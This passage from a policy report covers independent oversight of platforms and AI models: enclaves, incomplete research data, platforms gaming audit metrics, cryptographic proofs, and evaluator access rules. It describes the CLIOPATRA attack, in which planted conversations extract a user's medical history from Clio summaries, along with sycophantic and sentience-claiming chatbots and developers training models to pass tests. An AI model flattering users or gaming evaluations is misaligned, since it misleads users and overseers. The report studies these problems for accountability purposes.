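Both pilots ran a list of questions written in advance, but a good investigator often doesn't know what to ask until she sees something odd. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls on AI companies to let independent evaluators work inside them. The signatories want these evaluators to examine training, safeguards and real incidents as well as the models. An enclave that holds only a model and some prompts cannot support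 most of this work.

Enclave designers can reply that the technology will run any code that both sides approve. The 2024 pilot did not restrict the code a researcher could propose, and an evaluator can write a second set of prompts after reading the answers to the first. But approval could be slow. If each new piece of code took as long as the 2024 test, an evaluator with 20 follow-up ideas would need more than nine hours of joint calls. The parties could save time by approving a flexible tool once and letting the evaluator change the prompts freely, but flexible code is harder to check for ways of extracting the model.

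Evaluators can also use an enclave to examine a model's internal workings. Tinfoil has run tools in one that copy a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. These tools slow the model down much more than the encryption does, because they interfere with a shortcut that GPUs normally use. Activations can also help someone reconstruct the model, so the developer would want strict limits on what leaves the enclave.

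### If the enclave held a feed and its users' logs

Suppose TikTok loaded its recommender system and three months of French viewing records into an enclave. The enclave would hide the records from the overseer and from whoever hosts the machine. Unlike ordinary remote execution, it could also hide the overseer's test from TikTok. She could submit code, which TikTok would read and approve, that runs a classifier on each video and counts the teenagers who saw more than a certain number of flagged videos. She would load the classifier's weights and the threshold separately as secret data. TikTok would know that she was counting teenagers who saw flagged videos, but not which videos she considered harmful.

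An evaluator whose classifier is hidden could design it to recognise a video that only one user had watched. An enclave does not limit what the answer reveals, so the approved code would have to enforce a minimum group size or add noise, whatever the classifier was designed to detect. Users cannot review that code, so a regulator would have to do it for them. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes enclaves as one of two main ways to keep individual records hidden until software has combined them into a total. The other is cryptography, such as secret sharing, which does not depend on a chip maker but is harder to use for complicated analyses.

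The overseer could also test the recommender system with invented viewing histories. Amnesty's partners ran 12 automated accounts, which TikTok could in principle have detected. Inside an enclave, an overseer could feed thousands of histories to a copy of the system without TikTok seeing any of them. The copy would need the videos on offer at the time and all the other data the live system uses, so running it would take far more than one GPU. Like test accounts, invented histories would not show how a real teenager responds.

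Several platforms could put their logs into the same enclave to count how many people reposted an extremist video. Unlike simple secret sharing, the enclave could match accounts and remove duplicates. It would return only the total, without showing any company another's user list. If an attacker broke into the enclave, they would get the combined records.

This makes the hardware weaknesses more serious than in a chatbot test. MLCommons can replace a leaked set of prompts, at some expense, but nobody can make a leaked history of self-harm videos private again. Data protection law also applies inside an enclave. An overseer should therefore load only the records the question requires, and choose a host it could trust even if the enclave's encryption failed.

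## How can an overseer know that what it was shown is real and complete?

An enclave can run an overseer's code perfectly on a log from which the company has left out half its users. The answer would protect everybody's privacy and still be wrong. Attestation identifies the software, and differential privacy limits what the answer reveals, but neither shows where the data came from. An overseer who relies on a platform's evidence has to check three more claims:

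- The data are complete.
- The system she examines is the one users meet.
- That system behaves the same way when nobody is looking.

### The missing half of Facebook's users

The Facebook URLs dataset was incomplete. In August 2021 Facebook published its "Widely Viewed Content Report". Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021) reports that Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, compared the report with the URLs dataset and found that the two did not match. On 10 September Facebook told researchers that its data covered only about half of its American users.

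The missing half were people without a "political page affinity" score, Facebook's five-point estimate of users' politics based on the political pages they followed. People who rarely interacted with such pages had no score, and Facebook had accidentally filtered out all their activity. *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Alba, 2021) reports that Facebook told researchers its data on other countries did not appear to have this fault.

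Researchers had used the data for two years. Some said they had lost months of work and that doctorates were at risk, as Smith (2021), in *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers*, reports. The damage to published results varied:

- Guess and colleagues found that the first version of their study of the news feed had covered about 77% of the shares and 59% of the views in the corrected data. When they repeated the analysis, the patterns held, but many estimates changed slightly.
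- Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in an *Addendum to* their earlier research note, cut their estimate of fake news from 10% of clicks in Facebook's data to 7%. The dataset therefore overstated fake news by about three times instead of four.
- Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner, at the University of Washington, added a warning that their paper described only the half of American users who had a score.

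Nobody could have predicted in which direction the error would bias a result. Allen and colleagues report that the missing users clicked on fake news much less than other people. But in the figures from Guess and colleagues, the missing users account for 43% of views of low-credibility news and 41% of views of credible news. The two studies measured different behaviour over different periods, so both can be right.

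The error made Facebook look worse than it was, which counts against one researcher's suspicion that the company was undermining the research on purpose. Facebook apologised for what it called a technical error.

Allen and colleagues had already applied Facebook's threshold to their panel and got 7%, compared with Facebook's 10%, but they thought the gap might come from other differences, such as the panel's lack of mobile users. With the corrected data, the two figures matched. The error had therefore been visible in their comparison about six weeks before Facebook announced it, though nobody recognised it.

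### What X's published code leaves out

An overseer can have complete data and still examine the wrong system. X published much of its recommender code in 2023, when its owner, Elon Musk, promised that outsiders could "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". X released a major update in 2025. In a code audit from November, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how much of the updated system an outsider can check.

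The release has about 615,000 lines of code, far too many to read from beginning to end. They worked backwards from what the user sees:

1. They used X's public statements to list the parts of the system that X described as live or recently changed.
2. They started at the code that assembles the For You timeline and followed its connections to each of those parts.
3. They set aside code that the current timeline never calls.
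4. They traced each signal back to its source, or to the point where it left the published code.
5. They graded each part by how much an outsider can inspect, and recorded every "dead end", where running code depends on something X has not released.

Auditors can avoid false accusations by setting aside unused code. In 2023, X's code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. The 2025 timeline no longer applies those boosts, but some of the old code is still in the release, and an auditor who didn't realize it was unused could accuse X of still applying them.

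| Class | What an outsider can see | Example from X |
|---|---|---|
| I: Fully inspectable | The rule and its settings | Posts older than 48 hours are out |
| II: Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the settings X uses | How much a like or a reply counts |
| III: Interface only | A request to a hidden service and the form of its answer | Labels such as "spam" from X's language model, Grok |
| IV: Opaque | A name | The list of "evergreen" posts that get extra routes into the feed |

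Of the 11 components in Bekavac and Mayer's overview of the system, only the 48-hour filter has nothing missing. They found 13 dead ends: three in class II, six in class III and four in class IV.

X's release leaves out the most important decisions. To rank a post, a hidden model predicts how likely the user is to like it, reply to it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. X published 30 weights, all set to zero, which would give every post the same score. X replaces them with real values that outsiders cannot see. The checkmark is still an input to the hidden model, but nobody outside X can tell whether it raises a post's score.

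Grok also labels posts as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses this label only for metrics, and the published code is consistent with that. But services whose code X has not published could read the label, so the audit cannot rule out other uses.

Complete code would not be enough either, because outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but this public version has received only two substantial updates since its release. The audit does not cover the rewritten version that X published in January 2026.

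The audit is most useful as a list of things to request. A vetted researcher could ask for the real weights, Grok's instructions and a sample of its stored labels. The stored labels are essential because Grok may label the same post differently if an auditor runs Grok again.

### How to pass an audit without reducing harm

A company can make its system behave well during a test, as Volkswagen did with its cars. It can also change the system for other reasons while a study is under way, as Meta did in 2020. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) describes how a company can learn the way an overseer measures harm, then improve the measured result instead of the feed. This works even if the overseer watches all year.

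Suppose a regulator announces that software will give every recommended item a harm score from 0 to 1, and that the average score must not exceed 0.15. The same harmful video can circulate with different captions or thumbnails, and the software may recognise one version and miss another. Burnat and Davidson built a small invented catalogue with four harmless items and three harmful ones, each harmful item in an original and a disguised version. Three of the entries are enough to show the problem:

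| Item | Harmful? | Software's score | Score after the repair | Value to the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most valuable harmless item | No | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Harmful item, original version | Yes | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Same harmful item, disguised | Yes | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

A platform that maximizes value will recommend only the disguised version. Its recommendations then have an average score of 0.15, so the platform passes even though all of them are harmful.

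The proposed repair, the "semantic envelope", gives every version of an item the highest score that any version received. Disguising the video no longer lowers its score, so the platform has to mix in harmless items to bring the average down. If *p* is the harmful share, the average score is 0.95*p* + 0.14(1 − *p*), which reaches 0.15 when *p* is 1.2%.

The repair also provides a general guarantee. If every harmful item has at least one version that scores α or more, then:

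harmful share ≤ average repaired score / α

This holds because each harmful recommendation adds at least α to the total. In the full catalogue, α is 0.85, so an average of 0.15 guarantees that at most 17.6% of recommendations are harmful, whatever the platform does.

The guarantee depends on the software recognising at least one version of every harmful item. Meta's tools missed almost all the sensitive content in unhappy teenagers' feeds, so α could be close to zero in practice. At an α of 0.05, the formula allows a harmful share of up to 300%, which guarantees nothing. The overseer also has to decide which versions count as the same item, and a platform could invent versions that are not on her list.

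Burnat and Davidson tested the repair on 500 random catalogues with a limit of 0.20. The platform's best strategy was on average 100% harmful under the simple measure and 11.6% harmful under the repaired one. The catalogues were all invented, and the software recognised the original versions well, so the test gives little evidence of how the repair would work on a live platform.

### What each remedy can support

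| Remedy | Are the data complete? | Is this the system users meet? | Does it behave the same unobserved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic commitment | Stops later changes, but not earlier omissions | Fixes which model the company must account for | Preserves a record of past settings |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | Yes, for the outputs it covers | Only if the overseer picks the outputs afterwards |
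| Donated data and test accounts | Can expose gaps | Can expose different results | Partly, if the company cannot spot them |
| Unannounced sampling | Makes selective gaps riskier | Tests many real sessions | Yes, except for gaming of a known measure |
| Legal penalties | Deter false data | Deter false claims | Deter temporary changes |

### Fixing the record in advance

A cryptographic commitment lets a company lock in its records now and reveal parts of them later. TikTok could commit to each day's viewing log by computing a hash, or fingerprint, of each record together with a secret random number, which stops outsiders from guessing the contents. It would then hash the fingerprints in pairs, repeat this with the results until one fingerprint remained, and publish it.

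If an overseer later asked about a particular record, TikTok would reveal it with its random number and one neighbouring fingerprint from each level. She could then use these to recompute the published fingerprint. For a billion records this takes about 30 neighbouring fingerprints, because halving a billion 30 times leaves one. If TikTok had changed even one viewing time since publication, the result would not match.

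Commitments take very little time to compute. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a system that commits to a complete run of Llama-2-7B, a language model, in 5.8 milliseconds. An earlier system took 388 seconds to produce a full zero-knowledge proof of a run of the same model. The faster method opens only selected parts of the run for checking. It reveals some of the model's numbers and assumes that honest and dishonest runs are measurably different.

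A commitment would not have exposed the fault in Facebook's dataset, because it only preserves what the company puts in. To catch omissions, people have to look for records they know should be there. About half of Facebook's American users were missing, so if ten of them, chosen at random, had been able to look themselves up in the log behind the dataset, the chance of finding all ten would have been (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. The choice would have to be random because the people Facebook left out took little interest in political pages, and so were probably also unlikely to volunteer for a study of misinformation.

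### Proving which model produced a ranking

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a committed model produced a particular output without revealing the model. The company's computer writes the calculation as a long list of equations, each of which should equal zero if every step was correct. Checking them one by one would mean repeating the calculation. Instead, the verifier picks a random number *r* and asks whether

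*e*₁ + *r* × *e*₂ + *r*² × *e*₃ + … = 0

where *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on are the left-hand sides of the equations. If even one is wrong, very few values of *r* make the sum zero. With a trillion equations and 2^124 possible values of *r*, a false calculation passes with a probability of at most about 1 in 2^84. Further steps let the verifier check the sum without seeing or recalculating the individual terms.

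These proofs used to be impractical for all but tiny models. According to *NanoZK* (2026), one early system needed 67 minutes for a proof at the scale of GPT-2, and later ones took 16 to 22 seconds, though on different hardware. The newest work handles much larger models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a run of Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with about 32 billion parameters, and also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes checking random samples of the calculation instead of all of it.

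| | Sable | FlashProve | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion parameters |
| What the proof covers | All 4,096 tokens (word pieces) of a request | By default, one new token after 1,024 others | Random samples of the calculation |
| Proving time on one GPU | 92.5 seconds | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 450 seconds |
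| Proof size | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 MB | 8 MiB |
| Hides the model? | No | Yes | Intended, but the security proof is unfinished |

Generating a Sable proof costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices and takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public. An overseer of a commercial feed would need something closer to FlashProve.

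The same kind of proof can cover a recommender system. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) mentions that the ZKML compiler extended proofs to Twitter's recommendation pipeline. An overseer could use such a proof to confirm that a committed ranking model put a sad video at the top of a teenager's feed. The table's figures are for language models, so they are only a rough guide here. If a proof took 50 times as long as the ranking itself, proving one feed request in 10,000 would add 0.5% to the computing time the platform spends on ranking.

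*Confidential Guardian* (2025) applies the idea to an audit result instead of a single output. It proposes a proof that a committed model's confidence matches its accuracy on a set of reference data, within a public threshold. A platform could similarly prove what share of the videos its model recommends for a set of test histories are sad.

An important weakness of these proofs as evidence about a feed is that the company supplies the inputs. It could remove embarrassing videos from the list before running the committed model on it, and the proof would still be valid. To prevent this, the company would have to commit to the candidate videos, the user's history and any labels, as well as to the model.

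The proof may also cover a slightly different model from the one that serves users. Most models calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary with the hardware, while a proof needs exact arithmetic. Sable and FlashProve therefore prove a whole-number version of the model. Solberg found that Sable's version picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Sable's versions of newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two benchmarks, but even an honest company would have to serve the whole-number version to its users to prove exactly what the model they used produced.

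Song's design avoids the whole-number version by committing to the model that actually runs and allowing small rounding errors. This flexibility means that, at the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every response and still pass. Reducing the share it could skip to 10% increases the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6.

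### Comparing the platform's data with outside evidence

Giglietto discovered that Facebook had left about half of its US users out of a dataset for researchers by comparing two sets of figures, without using cryptography. Such comparisons are the most practical check on completeness, and the only remedy discussed here with a record of catching platforms' errors.

Comparing two sources is a stronger check when the second is more independent of the first. Giglietto found an error by comparing two Facebook products, but only because the error affected just one of them. A history that a volunteer downloads from the platform might share a fault with the platform's log. A recording made in the browser, like the one Bekavac and Mayer used to test the research interfaces, is a better second source because later deletions cannot remove posts from it.

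The French team that wants to study teenagers' feeds could use the same method inside its clean room:

1. Before applying, it runs a few dozen test accounts and recruits volunteers who agree to record what TikTok shows them.
2. It asks the regulator to require that the delivered data include these accounts, hidden among many others.
3. After TikTok delivers the data, the team looks up the accounts and compares the two records.

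This would require an exception to using new random codes for accounts, at least for people who have agreed to it. TikTok must also not learn which accounts matter until it has delivered the data, or it could take special care with those accounts.

A mismatch can have an innocent cause. For example, users delete posts, and some logging systems record a view only after a few seconds. The gaps in the histories of Amnesty's test accounts could also be innocent. A match is limited evidence too, because it covers only what was shown to the accounts being compared. Unless the volunteers include some of the platform's most vulnerable users, a match cannot establish that the platform's data includes those users.

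### Checks the company cannot predict

To catch a company that improves its feed only during a study, an overseer can wait until the company has committed to its records before choosing which dates to examine. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a proposal for monitoring AI computing, recommends random samples from records committed in advance because they limit the work of checking.

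A video platform would commit each night to its log, ranking model and settings. Months later, the overseer would pick sessions at random and ask the platform to open those records or prove that the committed model and settings produced the rankings. If the platform had used a different system in a fraction *f* of sessions, the chance of catching at least one in *k* random checks would be 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. If that fraction were 1%, 300 checks would give a 95% chance of detection. A record of settings would also have shown when Meta made its emergency changes.

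A platform can game a published measure by recommending disguised versions of harmful videos every day, so checking on random dates does not prevent it. The overseer could publish her definition of harm but keep the detection software secret, for instance inside an enclave, or ask people to rate a fresh sample of videos each time. As with secret test questions, someone other than the company should then be able to inspect her methods.

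### Penalties for false data

Persily, Social Science One's co-founder, called Facebook's error "a fundamental breach of promises Facebook made to the research community". He argued that it showed the need for government regulation, according to press coverage reproduced in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*.

The DSA now provides some of that regulation. Article 74 lets the Commission fine a very large platform up to 1% of its worldwide annual turnover for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to its formal requests. The Commission can impose this fine for negligence, without proving that the company meant to deceive it. The fine does not directly cover data that a company gives to researchers. But breaking Article 40 can bring a fine of up to 6% of turnover, and the Commission's preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok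 already cite incomplete or unreliable data, as Bekavac and Mayer note.

A penalty can support all three claims, but only if the company expects to be caught. If overseers had a 1 in 20 chance of discovering a false dataset, a fine of 1% of turnover would cost the company an average of 0.05% of turnover. Facebook's error went unnoticed for two years, although many researchers were using the data and Facebook had no evident reason to hide it. A deliberate omission would probably be harder to find.

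## Do these designs work for chatbots and general-purpose AI models?

Clean rooms, remote execution and enclaves can protect a chatbot's users as well as a feed's, but the overseer has less public information to start from. She can look up a TikTok video and ask how many people saw it, but ChatGPT conversations are private, and a record of what the system showed a user is also a record of what that user confided. Counting is harder too, because the model writes a new reply each time. To measure how often a chatbot encourages self-harm, an overseer first has to decide which of millions of differently worded replies count.

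She can still use test accounts and pose as an unhappy 13-year-old. The chatbot's replies depend on chance, earlier messages, what it has stored from previous conversations, and the company's hidden instructions, so she has to repeat each test many times. As with a feed, she cannot use test accounts to find out how many such users there are.

Her results can also go out of date within days. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, less than a week after releasing it, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. A study from earlier that month would have described a different product. Conversation logs are much more useful if they record the model version and hidden instructions that produced each reply, and if the company keeps old versions available for repeat tests.

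### ChatGPT under the DSA

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA as a very large online search engine, the first generative AI service in the law's strictest tier. The DSA has no category for chatbots. But it defines a search engine as a service that takes queries on any subject, searches in principle all websites and returns results "in any format" (Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*). The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that meets this definition because it can search the web. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function (Hajdari 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*), about three and a half times the threshold for designation.

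It is much less clear whether the designation covers ordinary conversation. Stan (2026) gives an example in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*. If a user asks ChatGPT to name the local election candidates, the DSA should apply, but it may not apply if she then discusses whom to vote for. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think OpenAI may still have to assess the risks of such conversations, because its duty covers both its service and "related systems", and the chat function is arguably one of these.

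A single conversation could even contain some replies that count as search and others that don't. *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) explains that ChatGPT automatically determines when a question calls for a web search. A teenager who asks about painless ways to die might get one reply with web links and the next without. If only the first counted as search, a researcher could obtain that reply but not the second, and would need both to understand the exchange.

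OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It will have to:

- assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to minors and mental well-being
- pay for an independent audit every year
- publish a repository of its advertisements
- give regulators and researchers access to data under Article 40.

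Researchers therefore have no right to ChatGPT's data yet. Once they do, vetted applications will go to Coimisiún na Meán. A team that applies in the first week of January should get an answer around the end of April, if the regulator meets its deadline of 80 working days.

Accounts differ on whether anyone has yet used this route to study AI-generated answers. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote on 4 September that AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, was already using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Twelve days later, at the conference Bruns attended, Katrin Weller said that regulators had not approved anyone. AlgorithmWatch may have applied but not yet received any data, which would explain the difference.

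Weller also warned that researchers understand search engines' internal data much less well than social media platforms'. Applicants will have to guess what OpenAI records until it publishes a catalogue, and perhaps afterwards. The public-data route will probably help less than it does on social media, because it covers only what is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, and most of what happens there is private.

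Advertising may be an exception. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in 31 markets a week before the designation, and it matches them to the topic of the conversation. Advertisers supply "context hints" that describe the conversations where they want their ads to appear. If OpenAI had to publish these hints, anyone could check whether a company had asked to show ads to users describing symptoms of depression. The DSA requires disclosure of how an advertiser targets groups of people, but Olaizola Rosenblat expects OpenAI to argue that the hints describe conversations instead. She wants the Commission to settle the point in guidelines.

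### Studying conversations without reading them

A company can have software read the conversations and show people only the patterns. Anthropic described the best-known system of this kind, Clio, in December 2024:

1. A language model reads each conversation and writes a short summary of, for example, what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details.
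2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, arranged so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups those that lie close together.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group.
4. The system discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate users.
5. A model checks the remaining descriptions for private information and removes any that fail.

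An analyst might then learn that a group of users asked for help with panic attacks at night, without seeing anything they wrote.

Anthropic tested Clio's accuracy on nearly 20,000 invented conversations whose topics it knew. Clio reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Invented conversations are probably tidier than real ones, which likely made the test easier. In Anthropic's privacy test, each stage of Clio's processing removed more private information, and a model that graded the final descriptions found almost none.

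A minimum group size protects a user only if the others in her group are real people. In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), outside researchers planted fake conversations designed to fall into the same group as a target's, so that the group would meet the minimum size and its description would repeat her details. In tests on invented medical conversations, an attacker who knew the target's basic demographics and one symptom could extract her medical history in 39% of cases. The automated privacy check failed to catch major leaks.

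*Urania* (2025), by researchers at Google, replaces the minimum size and the automated check with differential privacy. Software counts keywords across each group's conversations, adds noise to the counts, and gives a language model only the keywords that remain common. The model writes the description without access to the conversations, so one user's words can have only a limited effect on it. As is usual with differential privacy, a rare harm may be missed because it may not produce a common enough keyword. Clio's minimum size has a similar drawback for an overseer who is looking for a few dozen teenagers in danger.

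These methods protect users from analysts, but they do not make the analysis independent. The company chooses whose conversations to include, runs the tool, writes the question that the model answers about each conversation, and decides which groups to publish. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI classified more than a million conversations without anyone reading them and reported that 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. At 18 billion messages a week, that would be about 340 million. OpenAI excluded users who said they were under 18, so researchers cannot use the study to answer questions about teenagers.

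A regulator could let a vetted researcher choose the question and the groups to compare, while the company runs the software. To find out how often the software is wrong, the researcher would need to read some conversations herself, with the users' consent.

### Conversations that users hand over

Outside researchers have already studied real conversations this way. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore et al., 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically, many of whom came from a support group. The team drew up 28 categories and applied them to every message. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs. Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in long conversations.

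A company probably would not have published this, and a tool that reports only large groups might have missed it. But people who join a support group are not typical users, so the study cannot be used to estimate how common such conversations are. It also cannot show whether claims of sentience kept people talking or whether long conversations produced the claims.

An experiment can separate cause from effect. In 2025 researchers at the MIT Media Lab, working with OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 adults to use different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. People who chose to use it more tended to be lonelier at the end. But the researchers did not assign how much people used it, so lonely people may simply have used it more.

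### What each level of access can establish

An overseer who wants to know what a model can do, rather than how people use it, needs access to the model itself. A framework from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, divides access into three levels. Black-box access allows only queries. Grey-box access adds some internal outputs and often the ability to train the model further. White-box access opens everything, including the weights and training data. The framework, set out in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), also rates the security risks of each kind of access. Training records should be considered separately because they provide different information from the weights.

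| What the evaluator gets | What it can help her establish | Security risks that RUSI rates high |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether the model gives harmful answers to the prompts she tries | Bypassing the model's safeguards |
| Queries with internal outputs, such as word probabilities and unedited reasoning | How likely a harmful answer is, and what reasoning preceded it | Bypassing the model's safeguards |
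| Full weights, read-only | Which internal processes accompany a behaviour | Theft and accidental exposure |
| Permission to change the weights | Whether a dangerous ability returns after more training | Tampering, removal of safeguards, misuse and access that outlasts the test |
| Training records | What the model learned from, and whether it had seen the test questions | Copying the developer's methods, and accidental exposure |

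The second level can let an evaluator estimate how often a rare failure occurs with far fewer requests. Suppose a model encourages self-harm in one of every 1,000 replies to a certain message. An evaluator limited to queries would have to send the message about 3,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing this once. If the developer lets her submit a reply and see how probable each token, or word piece, was, she can multiply those probabilities to get the probability of the whole reply. From a single request, she could learn that a 20-token reply whose tokens each had a probability of 0.7 would appear about once in 1,250 attempts (0.7^20 ≈ 0.0008). This figure is only a lower limit on the rate of harmful replies, since the model could encourage self-harm in many other words.

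Explaining why a model behaves as it does requires even deeper access. Hurel and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on AI audits, argue that evaluators who see only inputs and outputs can mistake the cause of a behaviour. For example, a chatbot might refuse a question about suicide methods because of its training or because a separate filter blocked the request. The two refusals can look identical from outside, but a product that another company builds on the same model may not have the filter.

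Not even the full weights would show what teenagers have actually asked a chatbot. For that, an overseer still needs conversation logs.

### What the Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from the DSA, lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which came into force on 10 August 2026, sets out the detailed rules. These rules go far beyond what any developer has offered outside evaluators in the enclave pilots.

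The Commission can request access to a model through an API, as well as to its source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. It can ask to inspect and change the system's state while using it. Its access may extend to everything the developer's own staff can use. The request must fit the purpose of the evaluation, and it sets a deadline. It can also set minimum speeds, so that a developer cannot comply by providing an interface too slow for testing. The developer may not impose technical or other restrictions that significantly hinder the evaluation.

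One provision deals directly with mutual privacy by letting the Commission order the developer to switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation reliable and confidential. The Commission could also ask for access to the servers, which would at least give its experts a chance to check that the logging is off.

The experts have to be independent. The Commission considers their ownership, management, staff and funding, and any contracts they have had with AI developers in the previous 12 months. This could complicate selection, because the organisations with the most experience of testing advanced models often gained it by working with developers. The Commission must take such contracts into account, but they do not automatically disqualify an expert. A developer can object to an expert if it gives reasons, and the Commission may remove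 the expert if the objection clearly shows that the expert does not meet the legal criteria. The Commission can choose experts through an open call, keep a standing list, or directly appoint members of the AI Act's scientific panel.

In urgent cases, if the Commission sees a likely breach and a risk of serious harm, it can temporarily keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. A developer that wants to sell in Europe therefore has a strong reason to cooperate.

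These powers belong to the Commission, so a university team cannot use them to request a model's weights. The list of what the Commission may request does not mention users' conversations. An evaluator could use these powers to show that a model sometimes encourages self-harm, but would probably need the DSA to find out how often it has done so with real teenagers.

### RUSI's framework for secure access

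Researchers without the Commission's powers have to persuade a developer that giving them access is safe. RUSI's framework, published in May 2026, is meant to help both sides agree on terms. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, including people from AI companies, evaluation organisations and governments, and held three workshops. Their framework covers only closed models and does not address access by regulators.

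The framework matches each kind of access with risks such as theft, tampering, accidental exposure and stolen passwords. A rating is high if an attack would be much harder without that access, medium if the access makes a real difference to the attack, and low if it contributes only indirectly. Permission to change a model's weights is rated the most dangerous overall. Queries are among the least dangerous, but someone who collects enough of a model's answers can use them to train an imitation.

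Some of these dangers have already occurred. In 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The framework recommends that anyone who needs the weights work in a secure enclave or an environment that blocks exports. It also recommends passwords that expire automatically, security checks on staff, and access limited to what a particular test requires.

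The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. The rating for each kind of access also includes risks from access the public already has. Queries, for example, are rated high-risk for bypassing safeguards, but anybody with a ChatGPT account can try that, so giving an evaluator the same access adds almost no risk. A developer that overlooked this could use the ratings to justify restrictions that do almost nothing to protect people.

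A more serious tension arises because the framework recommends that developers log and review evaluators' sessions and monitor their query patterns. This would help catch thieves, but it would also show developers what evaluators were testing, which the Commission can prevent by having logging switched off. Google supported the project, and a developer's security concerns shape the list of risks, which has no category for a developer that trains its model to pass the test. A neutral host could keep the session logs and open them only if there were signs of misuse.

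### What developers offer voluntarily

The programmes that are easiest to join provide the least access. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 of API credit, and Anthropic has a similar scheme for AI safety research. Credit lets researchers afford many queries, but it does not by itself give them internal outputs, weights or training records.

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Under the programme, OpenAI checks the identity of security researchers and gives those it trusts models that refuse fewer requests. This lets them do legitimate defensive work that an ordinary model may refuse to help with, such as testing an attack. However, Hurel and colleagues point out that the programme covers only cybersecurity. A psychologist who wants to test how a model without safeguards talks to suicidal teenagers could not use it.

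Developers usually grant deeper access by invitation. They ask organisations such as METR and Apollo Research to test models, sometimes before release, and the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Policies differ widely, and some companies have allowed almost no outside access to unreleased models. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including internal components and versions without safeguards where appropriate. The code does not define how much access is sufficient, so an evaluator who receives only an API key may struggle to prove that a company has broken its promise.

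## Who should decide who is trusted, and who is liable when data leaks?

AI developers mostly choose their own outside evaluators, and platforms have long chosen which academics may use their data. A regulator, an independent intermediary or the researcher's own institution could make that choice instead. Each knows different things about an applicant and has different reasons to refuse access.

### Four possible gatekeepers

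| Gatekeeper | What it knows best | What it gains or risks by saying yes | Who can challenge its decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Its data and its security weaknesses | Some goodwill, but also a possible leak or embarrassing finding | Often nobody |
| Regulator | The law, and what the platform has told it in confidence | Evidence for its own work, but also a possible lawsuit or blame for a leak | The researcher or the platform, in court |
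| Intermediary body | Earlier applications, and how those researchers behaved | A useful track record, but also the loss of either side's trust | Whoever the law allows |
| Researcher's institution | The researcher's record and its own computer security | Grants and publications, but also fines and lawsuits | Usually only the researcher, through internal procedures |

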